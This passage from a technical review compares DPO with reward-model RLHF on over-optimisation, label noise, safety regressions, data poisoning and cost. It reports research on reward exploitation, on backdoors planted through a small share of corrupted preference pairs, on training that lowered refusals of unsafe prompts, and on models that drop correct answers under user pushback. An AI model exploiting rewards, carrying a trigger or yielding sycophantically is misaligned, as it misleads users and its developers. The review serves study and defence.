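In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, DPO, PPO and GRPO scored almost the same on news, where DPO beat SFT by 22 points. DPO's win rate fell by 31.8 points from Reddit posts to news, and GRPO's by only 3.8, because DPO did so much better on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the larger drop that DPO specialises too much in its training domain. The drop is a reason not to judge a DPO model by its score on familiar prompts, but it doesn't show that PPO or GRPO would do better on news. PPO scored 15 points below its starting SFT model on Reddit, which suggests that its training went badly. Karouzos and colleagues attribute part of PPO's apparent robustness to forgetting.

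They also trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on cooking questions. Win rates hardly changed, but the style of the answers was often wrong. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model explained how dripping fat causes smoke and oven fires. When the judge was told to penalise answers whose style didn't suit the forum, DPO's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The SFT model's fell from 60.1% to 57.1%, so most of the style mismatch probably came from the engineering data rather than DPO.

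### Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

A policy that trains against a reward model for too long exploits that model's mistakes, so its score keeps rising while its true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

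The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Under this formula, the gain falls back to zero when $d$ is $e$ times larger, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

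Larger proxy reward models and more labels raised the gold score a policy could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less, and gold scores for the policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

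DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still be over-optimised. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. At low beta, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of an epoch.

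DPO can still over-optimise without a separate reward model because it fits a reward, implicit in the policy, to a limited set of pairs. If that reward is too high for an answer that appears in no pair, the policy gives the answer too much probability, and the loss doesn't reflect the mistake. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy task with a small recurrent network and a single preference pair. DPO moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences not in the pair, and the amount varied between repeated runs.

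The two studies differ most clearly on model size. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model began to over-optimise almost at once and reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones, whereas Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference. This is probably because DPO uses a single network as both policy and reward model, so a small policy is also a small reward model. Length also explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model, which fits the idea that weak models learn simple patterns first. Park and colleagues' length correction did not prevent the decline.

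The shape of DPO's decline is less certain. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the form used for best-of-$n$, fitted about equally well.

Developers also get fewer warnings with DPO. In RLHF, a reward that rises while people's ratings of new answers fall is a sign of trouble. Like Mahadik and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found that the DPO loss had little relation to answer quality. The implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was no better a guide, so the only safe check is to generate answers during training and have someone judge them. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none.

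These curves can't show which method over-optimises sooner, because one study measured gold reward and the other measured win rates, on different tasks and models. Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, since reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same gain.

### When training to refuse makes a model comply

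Likelihood displacement can have serious consequences outside toy examples. Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers always ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a small reward model to rank answers with the same label. After DPO on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

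The models could already refuse fairly well, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training on such similar answers moved probability to answers that comply. Using the model's own answers generally helps DPO, but here it contributed to the problem by producing so many pairs of near-identical answers.

To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues computed a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. If $H_w$ is the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer, the score is

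$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

The first term is large when the two answers have similar representations. The score also tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so they adjusted it for length before filtering. Pairs of two refusals, or of two non-refusals, usually scored higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than the filter did.

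The filter discards at least 85% of the data, which is a large loss if the pairs were expensive to collect. A simpler precaution might be to use only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Janiak and colleagues did this for their safety data, and DPO made LLaMA much safer.

Karouzos and colleagues saw a similar reversal in OLMo 3 7B. After SFT on a stronger model's answers, 95.6% of its responses to prompts about violence were safe. The figure fell to 63.1% after DPO with the stronger model's answers as preferred and the dataset's original answers as rejected. It stayed above 95% with KTO and ORPO, and with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers didn't check whether likelihood displacement caused the drop.

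Razin and colleagues do not claim that such failures are common, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully. They did not run RLHF on the same pairs, so their experiment shows a danger in DPO but does not show that a reward model would avoid it.

### Random errors in the labels

Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer to another, and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped. The share of labels favouring the better answer falls to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 74%, and the best-fitting reward margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. With a 40% chance, the margin is 0.32. Random flips therefore shrink the margin but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are flipped. DPO and a reward model fit the same Bradley-Terry likelihood, so with unlimited data the margin shrinks equally for both, and the effect is similar to raising beta.

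A model trained on a finite dataset can memorise wrong labels. DPO is at some risk of this because it gives the most weight to pairs whose labels disagree with its implicit reward, as flipped labels often do. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a more robust loss, reports that with 20% or 40% of labels flipped, DPO models were generally worse after two or three passes through the data than after one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tested DPO and reward models on the same corrupted pairs. To test the reward models, they generated 20 answers with the SFT model and picked the one with the highest reward. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-5.

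| Model and task | Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, dialogue | Reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | Reward model | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, dialogue | Reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, summaries | Reward model | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
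| | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO lost an average of 17 points and the reward models lost between 14 and 15. PPO might have widened or reversed this small difference. Picking the best of 20 answers optimises only weakly against a reward model, whereas PPO can keep finding answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

Other studies of random flips differ on how sensitive DPO is. In *ROPO*, flipping 20% of labels cut DPO's win rate by 14.4%. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), the win rate fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) suggests that the win rate falls faster as noise increases. Below 30% noise, another ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten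 points, but above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Preference training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong.

Ordinary datasets may already contain many errors. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to identify suspicious human labels and reversed 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. DPO did better on both datasets with the reversed labels. Some of the reversals were probably mistakes, but overall they must have corrected more errors than they introduced, at least as judged by the evaluation.

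### Robust versions of DPO

If the flip rate $\epsilon$ is known, a developer can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the correction in robust DPO, or rDPO. Write $L_+$ for the DPO loss on a pair with its recorded label, and $L_-$ for the loss with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L_+ - \epsilon\,L_-}{1 - 2\epsilon}.$$

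When the loss is averaged over random flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on the correct label. The correction breaks down as $\epsilon$ approaches 0.5, where the labels carry no information. However, developers rarely know the true flip rate.

Wang and colleagues propose a loss called UDPO that tolerates an overestimate of the flip rate. If $\Delta$ is the implicit reward margin and $k = \epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, the loss is

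$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + k}{e^{\Delta} + 1}.$$

With $k = 0$, this is ordinary DPO. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, a pair with a margin of -4 has a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.98 in DPO. Training therefore largely ignores pairs that strongly contradict what the policy has learned. The table shows win rates averaged over both tasks and all three levels of added noise. It includes cDPO, which treats each label as slightly uncertain, and Dr. DPO, which gives less influence to pairs with a high loss.

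| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| cDPO | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| IPO | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| rDPO | 84.7% | 74.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| UDPO | 85.9% | 79.4% |

Not all of this improvement comes from handling wrong labels, since IPO, with its fixed target margin, achieved much of it. On summaries without added flips, IPO scored 86.5% with Llama, compared with 72.2% for DPO. The DPO baseline was probably over-optimised, so any loss that stops the margin from growing would have helped. Applying the same correction to reward-model training raised average win rates by about 4 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen.

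The evidence on the older corrections is mixed. cDPO did worse than DPO in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. *ROPO* reports that neither cDPO nor rDPO reliably helped, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' good results for rDPO. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr. DPO, found that cDPO's accuracy at ranking pairs fell from 63.5% to 55.3% when 40% of labels were flipped, almost the same drop as DPO's.

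Label errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to length, so that shorter answers won more often. Once 20% or more of the labels were wrong, Dr. DPO ranked pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO. A plausible explanation is that the model learned the false rule, so the correct labels then looked like errors. Human labelling errors often follow patterns too, such as favouring confident or detailed answers, so results with random flips probably overstate how well these losses work in practice.

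### Malicious labels

An attacker who can corrupt preference data may try to plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave harmfully only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, 2024) report that corrupting 0.5% of the pairs can be enough with DPO, while PPO-based methods need at least 4%.

Comparing these figures directly overstates the difference between the methods. The 0.5% figure is for pairs that the attacker chose for their effect, using inside access to the model. When the corrupted pairs were random, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%. The PPO figure comes from an earlier paper, in which one form of deliberate selection had not made the attack more efficient. DPO may therefore be easier to attack, but by less than a factor of eight if the attacker can't choose the pairs well.

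Longer training and lower values of beta also made Llama 2 7B more vulnerable to corrupted data. With 0.5% of pairs corrupted, its answers to prompts with the trigger had an average harmfulness rating of 2.1 out of 5 after two passes through the data and 3.4 after five. Making a model harmful without a trigger took far more bad data. Corrupting 25% of pairs, deliberately selected, had about the same effect as corrupting 50% at random.

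Backdoors are also relevant to conditional helpfulness, because they show that DPO can make behaviour depend on a small part of the prompt when the labels depend on it. The robust losses can't correct them, because those losses assume that fewer than half the labels are wrong for any given kind of prompt, and an attacker can make every label wrong for prompts with the trigger. Using a larger model is not a defence either, since the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that larger models often generalise the poisoned behaviour more strongly.

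### Which comparisons were equal

None of these experiments compared DPO with full reward-model RLHF using the same data and equally careful tuning for both. Janiak and colleagues came closest, using the same starting model and training data for both methods, but they tuned only PPO's KL penalty. They ran DPO for five passes with a fixed beta of 0.1, so better settings might have improved its results, especially on Qwen2. Karouzos and colleagues also used the same pairs for both methods, but their PPO model did worse than its SFT starting point on the task it was trained for.

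Wang and colleagues ran the fairest test of wrong labels, because they used the same pairs and tuned every baseline, but they evaluated reward models without reinforcement learning. For over-optimisation and poisoning, the DPO and RLHF figures come from separate papers.

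## What released models show, stage by stage

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training. These checkpoints show what the model gained in the DPO stage of a full-size recipe, with hundreds of thousands of preference pairs. They are weaker evidence about DPO itself, because the data changes along with the method. A DPO stage usually adds new prompts, answers from other models and a judge's ratings of those answers, any of which might have helped under a different loss. Developers also choose checkpoints partly by benchmark score, which slightly inflates the scores on those benchmarks.

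### Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest stage-by-stage record. It covers Llama 3.1 base models of three sizes, trained with SFT, then length-normalised DPO, then RLVR. In the table, IFEval uses the loose check and AlpacaEval 2 is length-controlled. MATH is a set of competition problems, and the safety score averages six tests.

| Size | Stage | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH | Safety |
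|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405B | SFT | 82.4 | 30.4 | 63.4 | 87.7 |
| | DPO | 85.0 | 49.8 | 59.9 | 85.5 |
| | RLVR | 86.0 | 51.4 | 67.3 | 86.7 |
| 70B | SFT | 82.1 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 94.4 |
| | DPO | 82.6 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 89.0 |
| | RLVR | 83.2 | 49.8 | 63.0 | 88.3 |
| 8B | SFT | 72.8 | 12.4 | 31.5 | 93.1 |
| | DPO | 81.1 | 33.5 | 42.0 | 87.2 |
| | RLVR | 82.4 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 85.5 |

At 405B, the DPO stage added 19.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, but only 2.6 on IFEval, which measures how often the model follows the constraints it is given. The two scales aren't equivalent, and a model that already passes 82% of IFEval has less room to improve. There was still some room, since a later model from the same institute reached 93.8 on IFEval.

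The AlpacaEval 2 gain was about the same at every size. The IFEval gain was 8.3 points at 8B but only 0.5 at 70B, which is too small to count as a change. For comparison, the 70B model's overall average ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across SFT random seeds.

All three models scored lower on safety after DPO. For the 8B model, about half of the drop came from one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. The model refused 88.3% of these after SFT and 69.7% after DPO. Its score on XSTest, which also penalises refusals of harmless prompts, rose from 90.4 to 92.4. A general shift towards doing what the prompt asks could produce both changes, but this is a guess.

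### Pairs aimed at precise instructions

Lambert and colleagues built preference pairs to improve instruction following. For most of their data, they adapted UltraFeedback's method and had GPT-4o rate four answers to each prompt. They used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen answer and a lower-rated one as the rejected answer. They also created more prompts with constraints by adding IFEval's 25 types of constraint to ordinary instructions.

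Highly rated answers often broke their constraints. When a program checked the chosen answers in more than 66,000 of these pairs, only about 26,000 passed. In roughly 60% of the pairs, DPO would have raised the probability of an answer that broke the instruction. Adding only the passing pairs to the training data improved the IFEval score by about one point.

Another set of nearly 20,000 pairs, called Persona IF, worked better. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one of its constraints, then answered the rewritten version. That answer, which was meant to break the original constraint, became the rejected answer for the original prompt. These pairs raised IFEval significantly while lowering the average score only slightly. They probably worked better because the two answers in each pair differ on the constraint, whereas in a checked pair the rejected answer may have obeyed it too.

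Because the training data used the same kinds of constraint as IFEval, a higher IFEval score may reflect practice on those kinds of constraint rather than better instruction following. An experiment with the SFT data suggests this happened. Removing the synthetic examples with IFEval-style instructions cut the 8B SFT model's IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6, but its score on IFEval-OOD, a new test with 52 other constraints, went from 17.6 to 18.0. These constraints include ending every sentence with an emoji and using words that begin with successive letters of the alphabet.

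The new test is therefore the fairer measure of DPO. At 8B, the DPO stage raised the score from 17.6 to 23.9, which is good evidence that the smaller model got better at following unfamiliar instructions. At 70B, the score went from 26.8 to 26.4. The 70B model's preference data did not include the Persona IF pairs, which might explain why it gained nothing. But it also started from a higher score, so the comparison can't show whether the missing pairs were the cause.

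### Trials with PPO, and rewards from a program

Lambert and colleagues tried reward-model RLHF twice during development. They first added PPO to the comparison of DPO variants mentioned earlier, in which the starting checkpoint averaged 55.7. Two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5, close to standard DPO's 55.2. Length-normalised DPO ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on its settings.

They later trained a reward model on one of their own preference mixes and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. They had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, while most of their preference experiments had used DPO. The trial shows that DPO was a reasonable choice for a team with limited time, but not which method would do better with equal effort.

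RLVR, the last stage, also uses PPO, but it isn't reward-model RLHF. It replaces the reward $r(x, y)$ learned from preferences with a program that checks each answer and gives 10 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts in the RLVR dataset were maths problems with known answers, and half were instructions with checkable constraints. The rise in MATH at 405B therefore shows what a further stage with checkable rewards can add after DPO, but not how a learned reward model would have compared with DPO.

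In one experiment, adding a reward model's scores to the program's verdicts worsened results on school maths problems and made the average scores noisier. However, a reward model worked better than a copy of the DPO model as the starting point for PPO's value model.

### Olmo 3 and delta learning

The Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3 a year after its Tülu 3. Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, had used judged pairs like those in Tülu 3. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used a newer judge and stronger models to write the answers, but the average score did not improve. They suspect that the answers had become too uniformly good to give DPO much contrast to learn from.

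Delta learning makes the difference large on purpose. A strong model, Qwen3 32B, writes every chosen answer, and a weak one, Qwen3 0.6B, writes every rejected answer. No judge is needed. Ettinger and colleagues also repaired the judged pairs by always including answers from weak models and rejecting the worst answer instead of a random lower-rated one. They tested each kind of pair on a 7B model in development:

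| Preference pairs | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 83.2 | 23.8 | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 84.5 | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| Judged, newer models | 80.8 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Judged, weak models included, worst answer rejected | 82.3 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| Delta learning | 78.6 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged | 83.0 | 49.8 | 60.4 |

All the new sets of pairs roughly doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, but none raised the IFEval score above the SFT model's. Delta learning alone lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points, while the usual variation between runs is a little under one point.

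This may be because the weak model isn't especially bad at obeying constraints. When it reasons first, Qwen3 0.6B passes 62.3% of IFEval's prompts but solves only 15.2% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Many of its answers will have followed the instruction, but DPO still lowers their probability.

The released models fit this explanation. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its DPO stage used only delta learning pairs. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and its DPO stage mixed delta learning pairs with judged pairs and some longer conversations. The table gives scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), in that order. IFBench is similar to IFEval, but the developers held it back as an unseen test.

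| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 81.7, 82.0, 85.6 | 27.4, 29.3, 32.3 | 21.8, 43.3, 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 87.7, 87.3, 88.8 | 29.7, 36.3, 39.7 | 42.2, 69.7, 59.8 |
| Think 7B | 77.9, 75.9, 88.2 | 30.0, 28.3, 41.6 | 43.9, 50.6, 52.1 |
| Think 32B (version 3.0) | 83.9, 80.6, 89.0 | 37.0, 34.4, 47.6 | 69.1, 78.6, 74.2 |

Both Think models followed constraints slightly less well after DPO, though elsewhere the paper reports a smaller fall in the 32B model's IFEval score, from 83.7 to 82.3. The Instruct models' IFEval scores stayed level and their IFBench scores rose, by 6.6 points for the 32B model. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose after DPO for all four models.

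The RL stage had nearly the opposite effect. It raised both instruction-following scores for every model and lowered AlpacaEval 2 for three of the four. When Ettinger and colleagues kept training Think 32B with RL for about three times as many steps, IFBench rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and AlpacaEval 2 fell from 74.2 to 69.1. This stage used programs to check maths, code and constraints, and a judge model to score ordinary chat, so not all rewards were verifiable. It did not use a reward model trained on preference pairs.

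Comparing the final Instruct 32B with the finished OLMo 2 32B is less useful, because the base model, the SFT data and the RL stage also changed. OLMo 2 32B scored 85.8 on IFEval and 38.0 on AlpacaEval 2, against 88.8 and 59.8 for the final Instruct 32B. The gap is again much wider on AlpacaEval 2.

### The same answers with and without a contrast

One Olmo 3 experiment avoids the problem of data and method changing together. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7B Think model after SFT and trained one copy to imitate Qwen3 32B's chosen answers and another with DPO on the same answers, each paired with a weak model's answer.

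| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 76.0 |
| DPO, delta learning pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 75.2 |

Training the model to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers lowered its score on all ten benchmarks. The developers think it had already learned from better examples during SFT. Using the same answers in DPO improved results, so the gain must have come from the contrast with the rejected answers. The exception was IFEval, where the score fell about as much with DPO as with imitation.

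They also tested whether DPO is worth keeping when RL follows, by running 1,000 steps of RL from the 7B Think model with and without a DPO stage first.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT and RL | 71.9 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 | 82.3 |

The model trained with DPO before RL finished 2.2 points ahead of the one trained without DPO. Each figure comes from one evaluation run, and a third of the lead comes from GPQA, a set of hard science questions and the noisiest benchmark in the suite. On IFEval, the DPO stage made no real difference by the end, because RL more than recovered the points lost during DPO. DPO seems to help RL by widening the range of problems the model can sometimes solve. Given up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO model solved more problems than the SFT model, and RL can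 then make those occasional successes more frequent.

In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen answer was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models trained on such pairs became wordy. For Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues kept only chat pairs and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on maths, where long answers help, but the developers nearly always preferred it when they tried it out. It also scored higher than the wordier version after RL. For the 7B model, they suspect this was because RL capped answers at about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model could do more within that limit.

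Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving once the preference dataset reached 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, but AIME scores kept rising, so the developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Delta learning also had an effect that these benchmarks don't measure. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues asked the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct 1,000 factual questions that the model could answer correctly, then challenged each correct answer with a message such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same through the RL stage.

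To find the cause, Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with parts of the data. Training on the delta learning pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase from the full dataset. When they swapped the labels on the delta learning pairs, so that the weak model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate dropped to 0.6%.

Almost nothing in the data looks like sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one exchange, and a user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones.

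The DPO loss helps to explain how the trait got through. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two unlabelled answers to a prompt, one from each model, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $C$ wrote $y_1$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_C(y_1 \mid x)}{p_R(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_C(y_2 \mid x)}{p_R(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

This has the Bradley-Terry form, so the reward that best fits the labels is $\log (p_C/p_R)$, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. The optimal policy is then

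$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO moves the policy towards whatever $C$ does more often than $R$, whether or not anyone wanted it. When challenged, Qwen3 32B gives way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. The training prompts contain hardly any challenges, so the formula can't show that the trait will carry over to prompts that do, but in the experiments it did. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models with different pairs of teachers. The log of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

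The signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the behaviour barely reduced that behaviour, and training on a random 75,000 of the delta learning pairs was enough to produce the full effect.

Other ways of building preference pairs avoid the increase in sycophancy. The official Tülu 3 8B, whose pairs came from judged answers by many models, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, its sycophancy rate more than doubled. On the Olmo data, six other losses that contrast good and bad answers, including KTO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, gave rates at least as high as DPO's. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. Blank and colleagues didn't test reward-model RLHF, but a reward model fitted to the same pairs would have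 the same best-fitting reward, so there is no obvious reason to expect RLHF to avoid the increase.

The size of the effect depends partly on how one interprets the test. Some of the 11 challenges are direct orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", and a model that had only become more obedient would also change its answer. It would then be following the latest message at the expense of the original question, which is not what the user needs. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covers only factual questions with a right answer.

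### Index and current use of DPO

Bilibili's small chat model gives a more modest example. Li and colleagues built more than 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. A reward model scored the answers for the writing pairs, and people wrote and labelled those for instruction following. On the company's own test of about 300 prompts, marked out of 3, the results were:

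| Stage | Instruction following | Knowledge | Open questions | Writing | Maths and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.143 | 2.218 | 2.695 | 2.469 | 1.951 |
| DPO | 2.178 | 2.123 | 2.735 | 2.593 | 1.963 |

Writing improved most, and instruction following barely changed, even though some of the preference pairs targeted it. Li and colleagues describe knowledge as essentially unchanged, but it fell by more than any category except writing gained. With so few prompts in each category, most of these differences could be noise. Li and colleagues also count length control as a success for DPO, but give no figures.

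The Index report appeared in July 2026, but it compares the model with others from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of what developers do now. Olmo 3 is better evidence that DPO is still used, though it was unusual among open reasoning models in using it. Ettinger and colleagues note that most such projects had left out preference training, and that SmolLM3, an exception, used DPO without any RL afterwards. Commercial developers disclose much less about their recipes, so it is hard to judge how common DPO is among the leading models.

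OpenAI's closing of its fine-tuning service is not evidence against DPO in particular, because the service offered customers both DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

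## What each method costs

DPO needs less memory, time and engineering than reward-model RLHF with PPO. The difference in time is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how fast the policy generates answers during training, and software for that has improved a lot since 2024.

### Memory

A model takes up far more memory in training than when it only runs. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. A frozen parameter needs only 2. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen. If the reward and value models are as large as the policy, the totals are:

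| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, reference probabilities computed beforehand | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 160 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 288 GB |

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, and nearly all of the difference comes from the value model, which trains alongside the policy. GRPO has no value model, so it needs 128 GB less than PPO and only 16 GB more than ordinary DPO. High memory use is therefore more a drawback of PPO than of reward-model RLHF in general. A smaller value model also reduces PPO's memory use. Tülu 3 paired its 405-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter value model in the reinforcement learning stage.

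Measured memory savings are somewhat smaller than this arithmetic suggests. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) proposes training a value model in advance, then freezing it and using it in place of the reward model as well. On eight A100 GPUs, PPO used 41.4 GB per GPU and the new method used 27.5 GB. This is a saving of about a third, compared with the 44% predicted by the 16-and-2-byte rule.

The totals leave out the memory a model needs to store intermediate results during training and to write answers. While writing, a model keeps a cache of what it has computed for earlier tokens. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 needs about half a megabyte per token, by the formula in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), so 64 answers of 2,000 tokens take up 67 GB. Many newer models share parts of this cache and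 need several times less memory for it. DPO needs no such cache, but it has to process two answers for each pair. The Tülu 3 developers saved memory by processing them one at a time, and the training loss was nearly identical.

Developers can also reduce graphics-card memory use by moving the optimiser's data to ordinary computer memory, though this slows training. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), who developed the open-source training library *OpenRLHF*, list PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model as possible with four RTX 4090s, consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

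### Why PPO takes longer

PPO's extra models don't explain most of the extra time. Besta and colleagues estimate that a backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If one forward pass over one answer counts as one unit, and all the models are again assumed to be the same size, DPO needs 8 units for a preference pair: 6 to train the policy on both answers and 2 to run the reference model on them. PPO needs about 10 units for a single answer: 1 to generate it, 3 to run the reference, reward and value models on it, and 6 to train the policy and the value model.

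GPUs train on an answer more efficiently than they generate one. In training, a GPU processes all the tokens of an answer together. To write a 1,000-token answer, the policy has to make 1,000 passes in sequence, and each pass reads all of its weights from memory to produce one token. GPUs spend much of that time waiting for data.

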